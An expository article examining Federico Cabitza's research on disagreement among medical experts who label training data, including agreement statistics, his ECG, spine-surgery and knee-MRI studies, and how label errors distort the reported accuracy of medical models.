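# Federico Cabitza on unreliable medical labels and expert disagreement in training data

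## How medical labels are made, and what happened when doctors recorded the same case

Federico Cabitza is a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca who works on machine learning for medicine. Since 2017 he has argued that developers train and test medical models on expert labels as if those labels were true, although experts often disagree about the same patient and are sometimes wrong even when they agree. His evidence comes from small experiments in which cardiologists, spine surgeons and, later, radiologists labelled the same material. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (June 2026), still lists unreliable labels first among the field's flaws.

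### Where the labels come from

Most medical models are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect many cases, such as photographs of the retina or electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity), and label each one, for example as "diabetic retinopathy" or "normal". A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. To test the model, developers run it on other labelled cases held back from training and count how often its outputs match the labels. The labels used in training and testing are called the ground truth, and both steps rely on these labels being correct.

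Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini (2017) note in *A giant with feet of clay* that the term "ground truth" comes from cartography, where it means information collected by going to the place on the map. Medicine seldom allows such a direct check. An autopsy or a biopsy comes closest, but far more often the reference is the opinion of a doctor who looked at an image or a trace. A person who assigns labels this way is called a rater.

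Some developers take their labels from existing hospital records, which follow conventions that have little to do with the patient. Cabitza and colleagues cite official coding guidelines from 2011 that told hospital coders to record a diagnosis as established even if the discharging doctor had called it "probable" or "suspected". Other developers recruit raters to label the data. They have usually used one rater, or the majority vote of a few, according to *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021).

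*CODE-II* (2025), a recent ECG collection, is one of the more carefully labelled examples. Forty-six certified cardiologists labelled its test set. At least two of them read every exam, and the final label depended on agreement between at least two. The developers then scored each cardiologist against the final labels. The cardiologists who read the most exams all did very well, and the developers say this is partly because the labels were based on the cardiologists' own agreement.

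Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020) name the steps in *As if sand were stone*. The diamond standard is the full set of labels from all raters. A reduction is a rule, such as a majority vote, that merges them into the gold standard, which has one label per case. With only one rater, the diamond and gold standards are the same, and the data don't show how a second doctor would have labelled the case.

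A model's published score therefore reflects its measured accuracy, which is how often it matches the gold standard. If the panel misses a heart attack on an ECG, a model is marked right for missing it too and wrong for detecting it. Developers usually can't observe a model's actual accuracy, which is how often it matches the patient's true condition, and some of them know this well. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg interviewed and observed experts who build medical AI. The paper describes ground truths that they assemble from different sources, augment and synthesise.

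### Counting agreement

If nobody can check labels against the truth, the next best thing is to check raters against each other. The obvious measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same label. It flatters the raters, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if one answer is much more common than the other. Take two invented pairs of doctors, each of which looks for one sign on 100 ECGs:

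| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors mark it present | 40 | 5 |
| Only one doctor marks it present | 20 | 20 |
| Both doctors mark it absent | 40 | 75 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 50% | 25.5% |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Both pairs agree on 80 ECGs and disagree on 20. With the rare sign, only 15% of all the marks are "present", so two marks drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%. Chance-adjusted agreement compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

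α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For the rare sign, this gives 1 − 0.20/0.255, or 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. The formula is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and with missing answers. Fleiss' kappa, the other common measure for groups, gives the same value here to two decimals. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between exactly two raters.

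In *Diagnostic Quality Assessment for Low-Dimensional ECG Representations* (2022), cardiologists judging the shape of ECG waves reached about 80% raw agreement on most features, but most of the kappas indicated only moderate agreement.

"Moderate" comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 and that medical researchers still use. On this scale, agreement is fair from 0.21, moderate from 0.41, substantial from 0.61 and almost perfect above 0.81. Landis and Koch themselves described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, was much stricter. He advised researchers to rely on data above 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. Labels with an alpha of 0.65 would therefore be unfit for use by his standard, even though Landis and Koch's scale rates their agreement as "substantial". Campagner and Cabitza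 (2020) compare the two standards in *Introducing New Measures of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement to Assess the Reliability* and prefer Krippendorff's, though they grant that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### The argument of "A giant with feet of clay"

Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini circulated the first version of their text in June 2017, when neural networks had just matched specialists at reading retinal photographs and skin lesions. They argue, from other people's studies rather than an experiment of their own, that medical records already contain medicine's uncertainty when developers receive them.

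Some of the unreliability in medical labels starts with the conversation between patient and doctor. In one cited study, when patients reported monthly chest pain from angina, their cardiologists' notes were compatible with that only 17% of the time. Coding adds more. When three professional coders worked on the same clinical research forms with the same terminology and the same instructions, all three chose the same core concept for 33% of the items, and each chose a different one for 23%. Some also comes from the illness itself. Older patients who come to hospital breathless, with a main diagnosis of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, regularly receive treatment for two or more of these at once, so a record with one main diagnosis simplifies their condition.

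The authors then discuss the reference labels behind the celebrated results. The developers of the retina network had scored it against the majority decision of a panel of ophthalmologists. Another study had found kappas between 0.27 and 0.34 for such judgments among eye-care providers in general, and between 0.58 and 0.63 among retina specialists. For skin cancer, the reference was biopsy, the most trusted one available, but specialists reading slides of difficult lesions had also disagreed, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.80.

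A model trained on such labels inherits their uncertainty. A doctor who reads a colleague's notes knows that an entry may be a best guess and allows for that, but the user of a model sees a single category with no sign of the uncertainty behind it. The authors give the example of carpal tunnel syndrome, a compression of the nerve at the wrist. Orthopaedic surgeons commonly diagnose it by physical examination and neurologists by measuring nerve conduction, and the two methods do not always identify the same patients. Developers who train a model on diagnoses from one method build in a preference for that method, which the model then applies to every patient.

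The argument is persuasive about the mechanism but weaker on the size of its effect. The retina kappas come from individual readers in a separate study, while the network's developers used a panel's majority vote, which should be more consistent than any one member's readings. The skin figures come from lesions that other researchers had chosen because they were difficult. The 2017 text does justify its practical advice to be wary of any model whose developers do not report how they obtained their labels, or who relied on one or two doctors, especially where agreement is below 0.8.

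### One ECG and six spine operations

Two years later, Cabitza, Locoro and colleagues (2019) measured the variation themselves in *The elephant in the record*. Their first study used a single ECG from a 77-year-old woman. Two cardiologists on the team drew it at random from an online teaching collection after excluding the easiest and hardest cases. It was graded 4 out of 5 for difficulty, which the team attributed to the underlying diagnosis, a kidney failure that is hard to detect. They considered the signs on the trace suitable for a standard reading.

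Cardiologists from institutions across Italy received an online form listing 39 features. For each feature, they chose "certainly present", "probably present", "probably absent", "certainly absent" or "don't know". Seventy-five completed the form, taking about nine minutes on average. Of their answers, 27% were "probably present" or "probably absent", and 4% were "don't know". On 18 of the 39 features, more than 5% of the doctors gave an answer that the authors count as an error, and on 10 features more than 20% did.

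To compute alpha, the authors merged the certain and the probable answers, treated "don't know" as missing, and dropped 24 doctors who had filled in less than 90% of the form. Merging the answers makes agreement easier to reach, because a doctor who was certain of an answer and one who only thought it probable count as agreeing. Alpha was still only 0.52. It was 0.57 for the 12 items that a doctor could answer from the written case description, and 0.35 for the 27 that required reading the trace.

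At least one later paper reports this result as coming from three ECGs, with an alpha no higher than 0.6. The original used one ECG, so the figure comes from a single patient, and another trace might have produced a very different number. The figure also depends on a form unlike any that the participants used at work. Despite the low alpha, significantly more than half of the doctors gave the same answer on each of the 39 features, so a vote among all 75 would have decided every label. Developers do not have 75 cardiologists, though. On a feature where 20% dissent, a single rater gives the minority answer one time in five, and the majority of three randomly chosen raters gives it about one time in ten.

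The second study left much less room for disagreement. Nine surgeons from one spine unit at the Galeazzi orthopaedic hospital in Milan each recorded the same six operations, which the unit had performed in the previous three months. One was on an injured spinal cord, two corrected deformities, and three treated degenerative disease, from a routine slipped disc to an uncommon fusion of vertebrae. The surgeons used the Spine Tango Surgery form, two pages of closed questions that a European society uses to collect data from many hospitals. They had used it for years and met regularly to agree on how to fill it in. For each operation, one of the authors gave them a summary of about 700 words with two or three images. The surgeons believed the study was about how long the paperwork took.

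Their average alpha was higher than the cardiologists', but not significantly, and was also below 0.8. (The paper shows the values for single operations only in a chart.) The team's answers showed a consensus on 65% of the items on the form, compared with all of them in the ECG study, but much of that difference comes from the number of voters. Among 75 voters, a little over 60% is a statistically clear majority, while among nine, a yes-or-no item needs seven or eight votes.

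The surgeons' result is the more informative of the two. They were colleagues with the same training in the form, and they read the same written account, so most of their differences must have arisen when they turned that account into ticks on the form. However, the electronic form let them select options that exclude each other on paper, which may have added some disagreement that better software would have prevented.

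### Natural variation or plain mistakes

Cabitza and colleagues call this variation "multiplicity" rather than a defect, and they trace it mainly to the ambiguity of the conditions that doctors have to describe. A doctor who fills in a record is interpreting a patient, and two competent, careful doctors can interpret the same patient differently. This does limited harm in everyday care, because the colleagues who read the record interpret it in turn. It becomes a problem when the data are used to train a model, because no one is left to interpret the records. Cabitza and colleagues therefore propose that record systems show the variation to doctors, an idea that Cabitza later extended to training data.

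The evidence that the variation exists is stronger than the evidence that it is natural. The authors concede that they cannot rule out errors. After discussing the results with specialists, including the four doctors who co-wrote the paper, they conclude that errors had a low impact. But they also report that the mistakes on the ECG form went beyond what the cardiologists had expected. The study's design cannot separate errors from natural variation, because each doctor answered only once and a slip looks the same on a form as a considered minority opinion.

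Researchers in breast pathology have both compared pathologists with a reference and given them the same material twice. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings of biopsy slides with diagnoses set by a panel of three experts, and 5,194 (75.3%) matched. Cabitza's 2026 editorial cites the study as evidence of how far specialists differ. According to AuntMinnie's *JAMA doctors often disagree on breast biopsy results*, 115 pathologists from eight US states took part. The 240 cases were 23 invasive cancers, 73 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), 72 of atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer) and 72 harmless ones.

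Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, as the pathologist Andrew Beck noted in *Progress in Medicine* (2015). The overall rate of 75.3% therefore depends partly on the mix of cases, 30% of which were atypia. AHRQ's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* notes that the researchers deliberately chose relatively difficult specimens and may have overestimated the error rate. The ASCO Post reported that the pathologists also had only one slide per case. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes how many in the profession resented the suggestion that a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. None of this undermines the contrast between 96% and 48%, which came from the same pathologists under the same conditions.

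*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who reread their own cases after six months agreed with their earlier report on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. On atypia, they agreed with themselves barely more often than the pathologists in Elmore's study agreed with the panel. This supports Cabitza's claim that disagreement is concentrated in ambiguous cases. But if doctors differ from themselves nearly as much as from others, a good part of the variation cannot be the settled view of a competent minority, which counts against him.

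Cabitza's alphas are not unusually low. The 0.52 for the ECG form falls in the same "moderate" band as most of the kappas in the 2022 study of ECG waves. Basile and colleagues mention a kappa of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer, though they chose it to illustrate how low agreement can go. *SAGE* (2026), a new collection of images from inside the digestive tract, offers a less selective comparison. Its developers had three medical experts label the same random sample of 100 images and computed alpha for each kind of label. Alpha was 0.757 for counting polyps and 0.694 for spotting instruments, both above Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. It was below that limit for the visibility of the image (0.580) and for whether the image showed an abnormality (0.621), the judgment closest to a diagnosis.

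## Thirteen radiologists relabel knee scans, and a new measure of reliability

The ECG and surgery studies had no answer key, so Cabitza could show how much doctors differed but not how often they were wrong. For the next experiment, he, his colleague Andrea Campagner and the radiologist Luca Maria Sconfienza had a panel of radiologists label scans that already had labels. They also proposed a new measure of reliability, ϱ (the Greek letter rho), which accounts for how sure the raters are and how often they are right.

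### The experiment

The scans came from MRNet, a collection of 1,370 knee MRI exams from Stanford University. Thirteen musculoskeletal radiologists (specialists in bones, joints and muscles) at the Galeazzi hospital each independently labelled 417 of them and rated their confidence in every label. Their experience ranged from a few years to more than twenty. The team also hid five extra copies of each of two harder exams in the sequence, for a total of 427 images, to see whether the radiologists would repeat their own answers.

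The two main papers describe the task differently. *The Elephant in the Machine* (2020), by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, describes radiologists deciding whether each exam was normal or abnormal and rating their confidence on a five-point scale. *As if sand were stone*, by Cabitza and colleagues, describes two questions, one about a torn anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) and one about a torn meniscus, and a six-point scale. The first version is probably right, because both papers give a single set of results rather than one for each type of tear, and two shorter reports on the same data also describe a search for abnormal exams.

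Conditions were worse than in a hospital reading room. Campagner and Cabitza note that the radiologists looked at low-resolution images on standard monitors and had no incentive to do well.

### How the new measure works

Alpha and kappa estimate guessing from how common each label is in the whole dataset, which gives odd results when one label dominates. Suppose two raters both answer "negative" on 99 of 100 scans and split on the last one. They agree 99% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are both exactly 0, since chance alone would produce 99% agreement. Statisticians know this as a paradox of kappa. (The example printed in *The Elephant in the Machine* is mistaken. Its raters agree on every case and use both labels, so their kappa would be 1.)

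The authors' alternative is to ask raters how sure they are. They treat a stated confidence c as the probability that the rater made a real judgment, and 1 − c as the probability that the rater guessed. A guess lands on the chosen label with probability p, which is either one divided by the number of possible labels or that label's share of the dataset. Once the rater has given a label, the probability that it came from a real judgment is the corrected confidence:

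ĉ = c ÷ (c + (1 − c)p)

For a confidence of 0.8 and two equally likely labels, ĉ is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.889. It is higher than 0.8 because knowing the label rules out guesses that would have produced the other one.

A pair of raters scores 0 for genuine agreement if their labels differ, and the product of their corrected confidences, ĉi × ĉj, if their labels match. That product is 0.790 if both raters are 0.8 confident. The degree of concordance, σ, averages these scores over all pairs of raters on each case, and then over all cases.

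But two raters can agree sincerely and both be wrong. The authors therefore multiply each agreement by the probability that the agreed label is right. If the raters are right with probabilities ai and aj, and their errors are independent, that probability is:

ai·aj ÷ (ai·aj + (1 − ai)(1 − aj))

For two raters who are each right 81% of the time, it is 0.948. Their agreement then counts for 0.790 × 0.948, or 0.749. The weighted reliability score, ϱ, is the average of these scores. If a third rater disagrees with the first two, only one of the three pairs agrees, and the score for the case falls to about 0.25.

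In the example of the 99 negatives, two raters with a confidence of 0.8 would get a σ between 0.63 and 0.78, depending on the choice of p. It is debatable whether this improves on the kappa of 0, which reflects that raters who call almost everything negative have given little evidence that they can recognise a positive. The authors accept that a measure should discount agreement on a dominant label when there is no other information about guessing, but they argue that stated confidence provides that information. More practically, σ and ϱ also work for single cases, so developers could use them to find the cases with the most reliable labels.

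### What the radiologists' labels showed

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average match with MRNet's labels | 0.81 |
| Percent agreement between radiologists | 0.82 |
| Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa | 0.63 |
| σ | 0.62 |
| ϱ, competence taken from the match with MRNet | 0.58 |
| ϱ, competence taken from a statistical model | 0.45 |

The alpha of 0.63 is below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. Basile and colleagues give alpha as 0.76 in the 2023 version of their paper, but that does not fit the other figures, because with 82% agreement and 55% of the exams normal, alpha has to be close to 0.63. They also report that no radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the cases.

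At least ten of the thirteen radiologists agreed on 322 of the 427 images, which the authors call an overwhelming majority. The majority contradicted MRNet's label on 61 images (14%), and in 25 of these (6% of the total) it was overwhelming. Judged by MRNet's labels, overwhelming majorities were wrong in 8% of cases and narrow ones in 34%, so a label with broad support was much safer. This contradicts the authors' conclusion that agreement and accuracy are "orthogonal", meaning that one provides no information about the other. Still, an 8% error rate is too high to treat a near-unanimous panel as proof.

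Campagner and Cabitza used the hidden copies to calculate each radiologist's self-agreement, the probability that two of that person's labels for the same image match. With two possible labels, it cannot fall below 0.50, the score of someone who labels three of the six copies one way and three the other. The average was 0.58 for one exam and 0.51 for the other. The highest individual score was 0.72, or five matching labels out of six, so none of the thirteen radiologists labelled all six copies of either exam the same way. The team had chosen both exams for their difficulty. On scans like these, a single radiologist's label is close to random and hard to describe as a considered view, though two exams are too few to generalise from.

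### Shared errors or wrong labels

If thirteen radiologists were each right 81% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 99.5% of the time, or on all but two or three of the 427 images. The actual majority differed from MRNet's labels on 61 images. It matched them 86% of the time, no more often than the best single radiologist did. Either the radiologists tended to make the same mistakes, or some of MRNet's labels are wrong.

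Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018) report in *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging* that they extracted those labels by hand, one for each exam, from the hospital's written reports. For 120 exams set aside for testing, they also took the majority vote of three musculoskeletal radiologists, who could see the full images, the original report, the patient's history and any follow-up exams. Those 120 exams form a hidden test set, according to Stanford ML Group's *What is the MRNet Dataset?*, so the 417 exams that the Italian radiologists labelled almost certainly carried the labels from the reports.

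For the same 120 exams, there were 96 abnormal knees according to the reports and 99 according to the panel. The counts for meniscal tears were 59 and 65, so the labels must have differed on at least six exams, or 5%. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, and the panel had read the reports before voting. Surgeons did not confirm the diagnosis in every case, a limitation Bien and colleagues list in their study.

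Even the three panel members had a kappa of only 0.508 on whether a knee was abnormal, compared with 0.800 for ACL tears and 0.745 for meniscal tears. The low figure is partly due to the kappa paradox. More than 80% of these knees were abnormal, and with such an uneven mix, a kappa of 0.508 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 86%, slightly higher than the Italian radiologists' agreement.

Cabitza warned in 2017 about labels that developers take from hospital records. Three years later he and his colleagues treated such labels as the truth, and *As if sand were stone* calls the radiologists' agreement with them "actual accuracy". That term seems too strong, because by the study's figures MRNet's labels were about as close to the panel's as a fourteenth radiologist's would have been. Two radiologists agreed with each other 82% of the time, and a radiologist agreed with MRNet 81% of the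 time. Each radiologist matched the majority of the others in 87% of cases, and MRNet matched the majority in 86%.

MRNet may not be wrong on all 61 images, because the radiologists may have made the same mistakes on some of them. Independent raters who were each right 90% of the time would also agree with each other 82% of the time, and their majority would almost always be right. But such raters would split closely, with fewer than ten giving the same answer, on only about 15 of the 427 images. The radiologists split that closely on 105. Some exams were evidently hard for most of the panel, whether or not MRNet's labels are right, and raters can easily make the same mistake on hard exams. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that doctors fail more often on complex cases and that strongly correlated errors make a majority vote less accurate than the usual calculations suggest.

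MRNet's labels also have one clear advantage, which is that they came from doctors who examined patients' full scans for clinical use, while the Italian radiologists looked at reduced copies. In Stanford's own test, seven general radiologists with full-quality images agreed with the specialist panel 89% of the time on whether an exam was normal or abnormal. With the Italian study's mix of normal and abnormal knees, that figure would be about 87%, still higher than the Italian specialists' 81%. Image quality may explain some of the gap, but the two groups also read different exams and were scored against different reference labels.

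The 61 disagreements probably include both shared mistakes by the panel and errors in MRNet, but the published totals aren't enough to work out the proportions. Cabitza's general claim holds either way, because if each knee is really either normal or abnormal, every one of the 61 images has a wrong label in one of two gold standards that a developer would normally trust. His specific figures are less certain, since the 81% accuracy, the 14% of wrong majorities and the ϱ of 0.58 all assume that MRNet was right every time.

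Other ways of combining the same thirteen opinions helped only slightly. In *Collective Intelligence Has Increased Diagnostic Performance Compared with Expert Radiologists*, Gitto, Campagner and colleagues (2020) raised the match with MRNet from 86% to 87% by giving confident votes more weight, and to 88% by keeping only the most accurate raters. Discussion between raters may help more. In a small study that UCSF describes, radiologists read 36 knee MRIs and settled on each answer together, anonymously and in real time. Their joint answers beat both the majority vote and the most confident vote.

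### Weaknesses of ϱ

The measure depends on confidence ratings, and the study gives little reason to trust them. The radiologists gave 57% of their wrong labels with high confidence, though this is weak evidence on its own because they gave high ratings most of the time, whether they were right or wrong. More confident radiologists were not reliably more accurate (the correlation was 0.43, which was not statistically significant with only thirteen people). Confidence was also a poor guide to self-agreement, with a correlation of 0.22. This is a more serious problem for the measure, because σ treats confidence as the probability that a rater is not guessing, and a rater who isn't guessing should give the same answer twice.

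The authors reply that σ was 0.62, almost the same as alpha, and they take this as confirmation that confidence is a workable stand-in for chance. The match seems more like luck, because σ would have been about 0.74 with the same labels if every radiologist had reported a confidence of 0.9. A panel that agreed on every case with a confidence of 0.8 would have a σ of only 0.79. So the cut-offs that Krippendorff proposed for alpha do not carry over to σ or ϱ, although the authors apply his 0.667 to ϱ.

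Cabitza and colleagues also measured how much each radiologist's confidence ratings varied across the hidden copies, and used this to put a range around ϱ, from 0.51 to 0.64, to account for unstable confidence. The ratings were fairly steady, but the radiologists kept changing their labels on the same copies. The range therefore leaves out the variation in labels, which was much larger than the variation in confidence.

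Estimating the raters' competence is also difficult. The authors could compare their radiologists with MRNet, but most developers who collect labels have no such reference. One suggested substitute is to count how often each rater matches the majority of the others. This is circular because raters who share a mistake will confirm each other's competence, and weighting by competence was supposed to detect that kind of agreement. The authors answer that they tried both methods and got 0.81 against MRNet and 0.87 against the majority, a difference they call not significant (p = 0.68). Yet the confidence intervals they report, 0.80 to 0.82 and 0.86 to 0.88, do not overlap. The test gives a p-value of 0.68 if each method is treated as having produced only thirteen yes-or-no answers. With more than 5,500 labels, a six-point gap is far too large to be chance.

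In practice, the circularity barely changes the score. An accuracy of 0.87 instead of 0.81 would raise ϱ from about 0.59 to 0.61, because the weight is close to 1 for any two competent raters. A larger problem is that the weight assumes independent errors. By the formula, when two of these radiologists agree, they should be right about 95% of the time. But if pairs agree on 82% of images and each radiologist matches MRNet on 81%, as they do on average in the study, then both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 10%. Judged by MRNet's labels, an agreed label was therefore right only 88% of the time, so the correction for shared mistakes misses more than half of them.

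The authors' other way to estimate competence without a reference is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and predicts success from a person's ability and the difficulty of the task. It gave the ϱ of 0.45, which they present as a sound and conservative estimate. But with a σ of 0.62, ϱ would be that low only if the raters were right about 62% of the time, far less than the 81% measured against MRNet. On the same labels, the choice of method changes ϱ by 0.13, which is more than the gap between alpha and the higher of the two ϱ values.

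Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that developers who merge several ratings into one should report the reliability of the merged label, which is higher than that of a single rating. Both σ and ϱ are averages over pairs of raters, so they do not rise as a panel grows, even if its majority vote becomes more accurate. In the worked example with one dissenter, the case scored about 0.25, but the majority label is right 81% of the time if the three raters err independently and the two labels are equally likely beforehand. Cabitza and colleagues found that groups of radiologists with a higher ϱ produced more accurate majority labels, but the correlation was moderate (0.46), and they drew all the groups from the same thirteen people.

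Other research groups do not appear to have adopted ϱ. Basile and colleagues, including Cabitza, list "rho" beside kappa and alpha as a measure of agreement in a 2021 paper. Cabitza's laboratory has since built a free online tool for assessing medical AI, described in *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy* (Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, 2023). One of the tool's six steps checks how far raters agree on the ground truth.

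## What label errors do to a model's reported accuracy

Cabitza and his colleagues argue that a model's measured accuracy (how often it matches the labels) overstates its actual accuracy (how often it matches the patients' true conditions), and they calculate by how much. They call measured accuracy "theoretical accuracy" because it equals actual accuracy only if every label is correct.

### Two examples and a chart

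*The Elephant in the Machine* gives the example of a model that scores 98% on labels that are 85% right. It puts the model's actual accuracy at 83% (0.98 × 0.85), which means the model is wrong in about one case in six.

In *As if sand were stone*, Cabitza and colleagues imagine a model that scores 96% on labels from three radiologists, each of whom is right 89% of the time. They conclude that the model would be "at most 93% accurate". They print only the result, but the steps are easy to reconstruct. A majority vote of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two of them are:

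0.89³ + 3 × 0.89² × 0.11 = 0.966

Multiplying the labels' accuracy of 0.966 by the model's score of 0.96 gives 0.93. For raters who are right 81% of the time, the same steps give labels that are 90.5% right and a model that is 87% accurate, the paper's figure for "average diagnosticians".

*The Elephant in the Machine* also presents the multiplication as a chart. A developer starts from ϱ, the group's reliability score, and reads off the expected accuracy of the majority labels, then the actual accuracy of a model that scores 95%, 90% or 85% on those labels. At a ϱ of 0.67, the lowest value the authors would accept, all three models lose about 6 points. Developers often choose between models that differ by much less. A hospital can also use the chart in reverse. If it needs an actual accuracy of 90% and expects a model to score 95%, the labels must be about 95% right, which requires a ϱ of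 at least 0.7.

Inferring label accuracy from ϱ is doubtful, because a larger panel's majority vote is usually more accurate but its ϱ is no higher. The group has also been inconsistent about what "theoretical accuracy" means. *A Question of Trust* (Campagner, Angius and Cabitza, 2023) reprints the chart with a caption that defines it as accuracy on a perfectly correct dataset. By that definition, theoretical accuracy would already be the actual accuracy, and there would be nothing to subtract.

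### What the two figures allow

Suppose a test set has 100 patients, each either ill or healthy, and 15 of them have the wrong label. A model matches 98 of the 100 labels, as in the 83% example. If both mismatches fall on wrong labels, the model is right about 87 patients, those two plus the 85 with correct labels, but if both fall on correct labels, it is right about only 83.

The same reasoning works for any measured accuracy x and label accuracy g. Let c be the share of all cases in which the label is wrong and the model repeats the mistake. The model is right in two situations: it matches a correct label (x − c of all cases), or it differs from a wrong one (1 − g − c of all cases). Adding these gives:

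actual accuracy = x + 1 − g − 2c

Actual accuracy is lowest when the model repeats every wrong label, so that c = 1 − g and actual accuracy is x + g − 1. It is highest when the model repeats as few wrong labels as possible. If x is no higher than g, c can be zero. Otherwise, the model has matched more labels than there are correct ones, so c must be at least x − g. In both cases, the highest possible actual accuracy is 1 − |x − g|.

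| Measured accuracy | Label accuracy | Lowest actual accuracy | Cabitza's multiplication | Highest actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| 96% | 96.6% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| 85% | 85% | 70% | 72% | 100% |

Cabitza's figure of 83% is roughly right. A model can score 98% on such labels only by repeating at least 13 of every 15 labeling mistakes, so its actual accuracy can vary only slightly.

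The claim of "at most 93%" is wrong, because 93% is close to the minimum. Multiplication always gives a result near the bottom of the range, only (1 − x)(1 − g) above it. It amounts to assuming that the model matches wrong labels as readily as correct ones, so this model would repeat 96% of the panel's mistakes. That is very different from assuming that the model and the panel make their mistakes independently. In that case measured accuracy would be ag + (1 − a)(1 − g), where a is actual accuracy, and solving for a gives:

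a = (x + g − 1) ÷ (2g − 1)

For the model that scores 96%, this comes to 99.3%. The maximum would be 93% only if the three radiologists always made the same mistakes. Voting would then add nothing, the labels would be 89% right, and the model's actual accuracy would lie between 85% and 93%.

When a model scores 85% on labels that are 85% right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. It could be right about every patient and lose points only where the labels are wrong. It could also repeat every wrong label, make all its other mistakes on correctly labelled patients, and be right only 70% of the time.

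### When a model copies mistakes

Where a model falls in that range depends mostly on whether the labelling mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose radiologists regularly mistake a harmless shadow on knee scans for a tear. The shadow appears in many training images labelled "tear", so the model learns to call it a tear. If the same radiologists labelled the test set, the model's mistakes will match theirs and count as correct answers. Cabitza argues that measured accuracy is then too high.

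Random slips have the opposite effect and lower a model's reported accuracy. If a tired rater occasionally ticks the wrong box, nothing in the image predicts the mistake, and most similar images still carry the correct label. With enough examples, a model can learn the correct answer and then be marked wrong wherever a rater mislabeled a test image. Even a perfect model would score only 85% on labels that are 85% right. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point about genuine human experts, whose measured scores also drop when the labels are uncertain.

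*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes two effects of random label errors. Developers need more data to train an equally good model, and the model's measured error rises even if the model actually performs no worse. The paper also cites a finding that label errors in standard chest X-ray collections are most common for the oldest patients. A model could therefore appear to perform worse for older people only because their labels are worse.

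Random errors can thus reverse the direction of the correction that Cabitza proposes. His chart shows a loss of 6 points at a ϱ of 0.67, which implies that about 94% of the labels are right. If the other 6% were random errors, a model that scored 85% would be right about 90% of the time, whereas subtracting the chart's 6 points gives about 79%.

*As if sand were stone* gives the mathematics for this more hopeful case in an appendix. It cites a theorem that a training algorithm can still learn an accurate rule when labels are wrong with a fixed probability η below one half, but the number of examples that guarantees this grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². At an error rate of 15% the factor is about two, and at 30% it is just over six.

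In their appendix, Cabitza and colleagues apply this theorem to majority-vote labels. For their three radiologists, whose joint labels are wrong 3.4% of the time, the factor is only 1.15, so developers could make up for these errors with about 15% more data. Yet the paper's conclusion limits the model to 93% accuracy. The two results differ because the researchers treat the errors as random in the appendix but assume in the conclusion that the model copies nearly all of them.

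Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell tested the effect of errors in training labels in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023). They took 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half with pneumonia and half normal, and switched between 5% and 25% of the labels. In some versions they switched labels in both directions, as tired readers might, and in others in only one direction, to imitate readers who see pneumonia too often or too rarely. They trained a small neural network on each version five times and tested it on 624 images whose labels they had not changed, so the results reflect actual performance as far as the original labels are right.

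They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The network's AUC fell from 0.79 to as low as 0.65 as label errors increased. A second version, trained to give similar outputs for differently flipped copies of the same image, did better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.84. They found no significant difference between the effects of random and one-sided errors on either version.

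This result does not show that systematic mistakes are harmless. Hibi and colleagues chose at random which images to mislabel, even for the one-sided errors, so the network could not predict from an image whether a reader would get it wrong. The experiment therefore did not include the kind of mistake that worries Cabitza most. One-sided errors of this kind mainly make a model report pneumonia too often or too rarely. They affect its ranking of the images much less, and AUC depends only on that ranking. Hibi and colleagues write that a bias shared by all readers, for example because the area around a lesion is ambiguous, would be nearly impossible to correct.

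More recent evidence suggests that models and doctors have trouble with the same images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examined magnified photographs of skin lesions that several neural networks had consistently misclassified. Dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels fell from a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08 on these, barely better than chance. Their agreement with each other also fell, from 0.456 to 0.275. If doctors like these had labelled a test set, many of their mistakes would have been on images that models also get wrong, and some of the models' errors would have been counted as correct. The errors of models and doctors are therefore unlikely to be independent, though this does not establish that models repeat 96% of a panel's mistakes.

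### How many raters are enough

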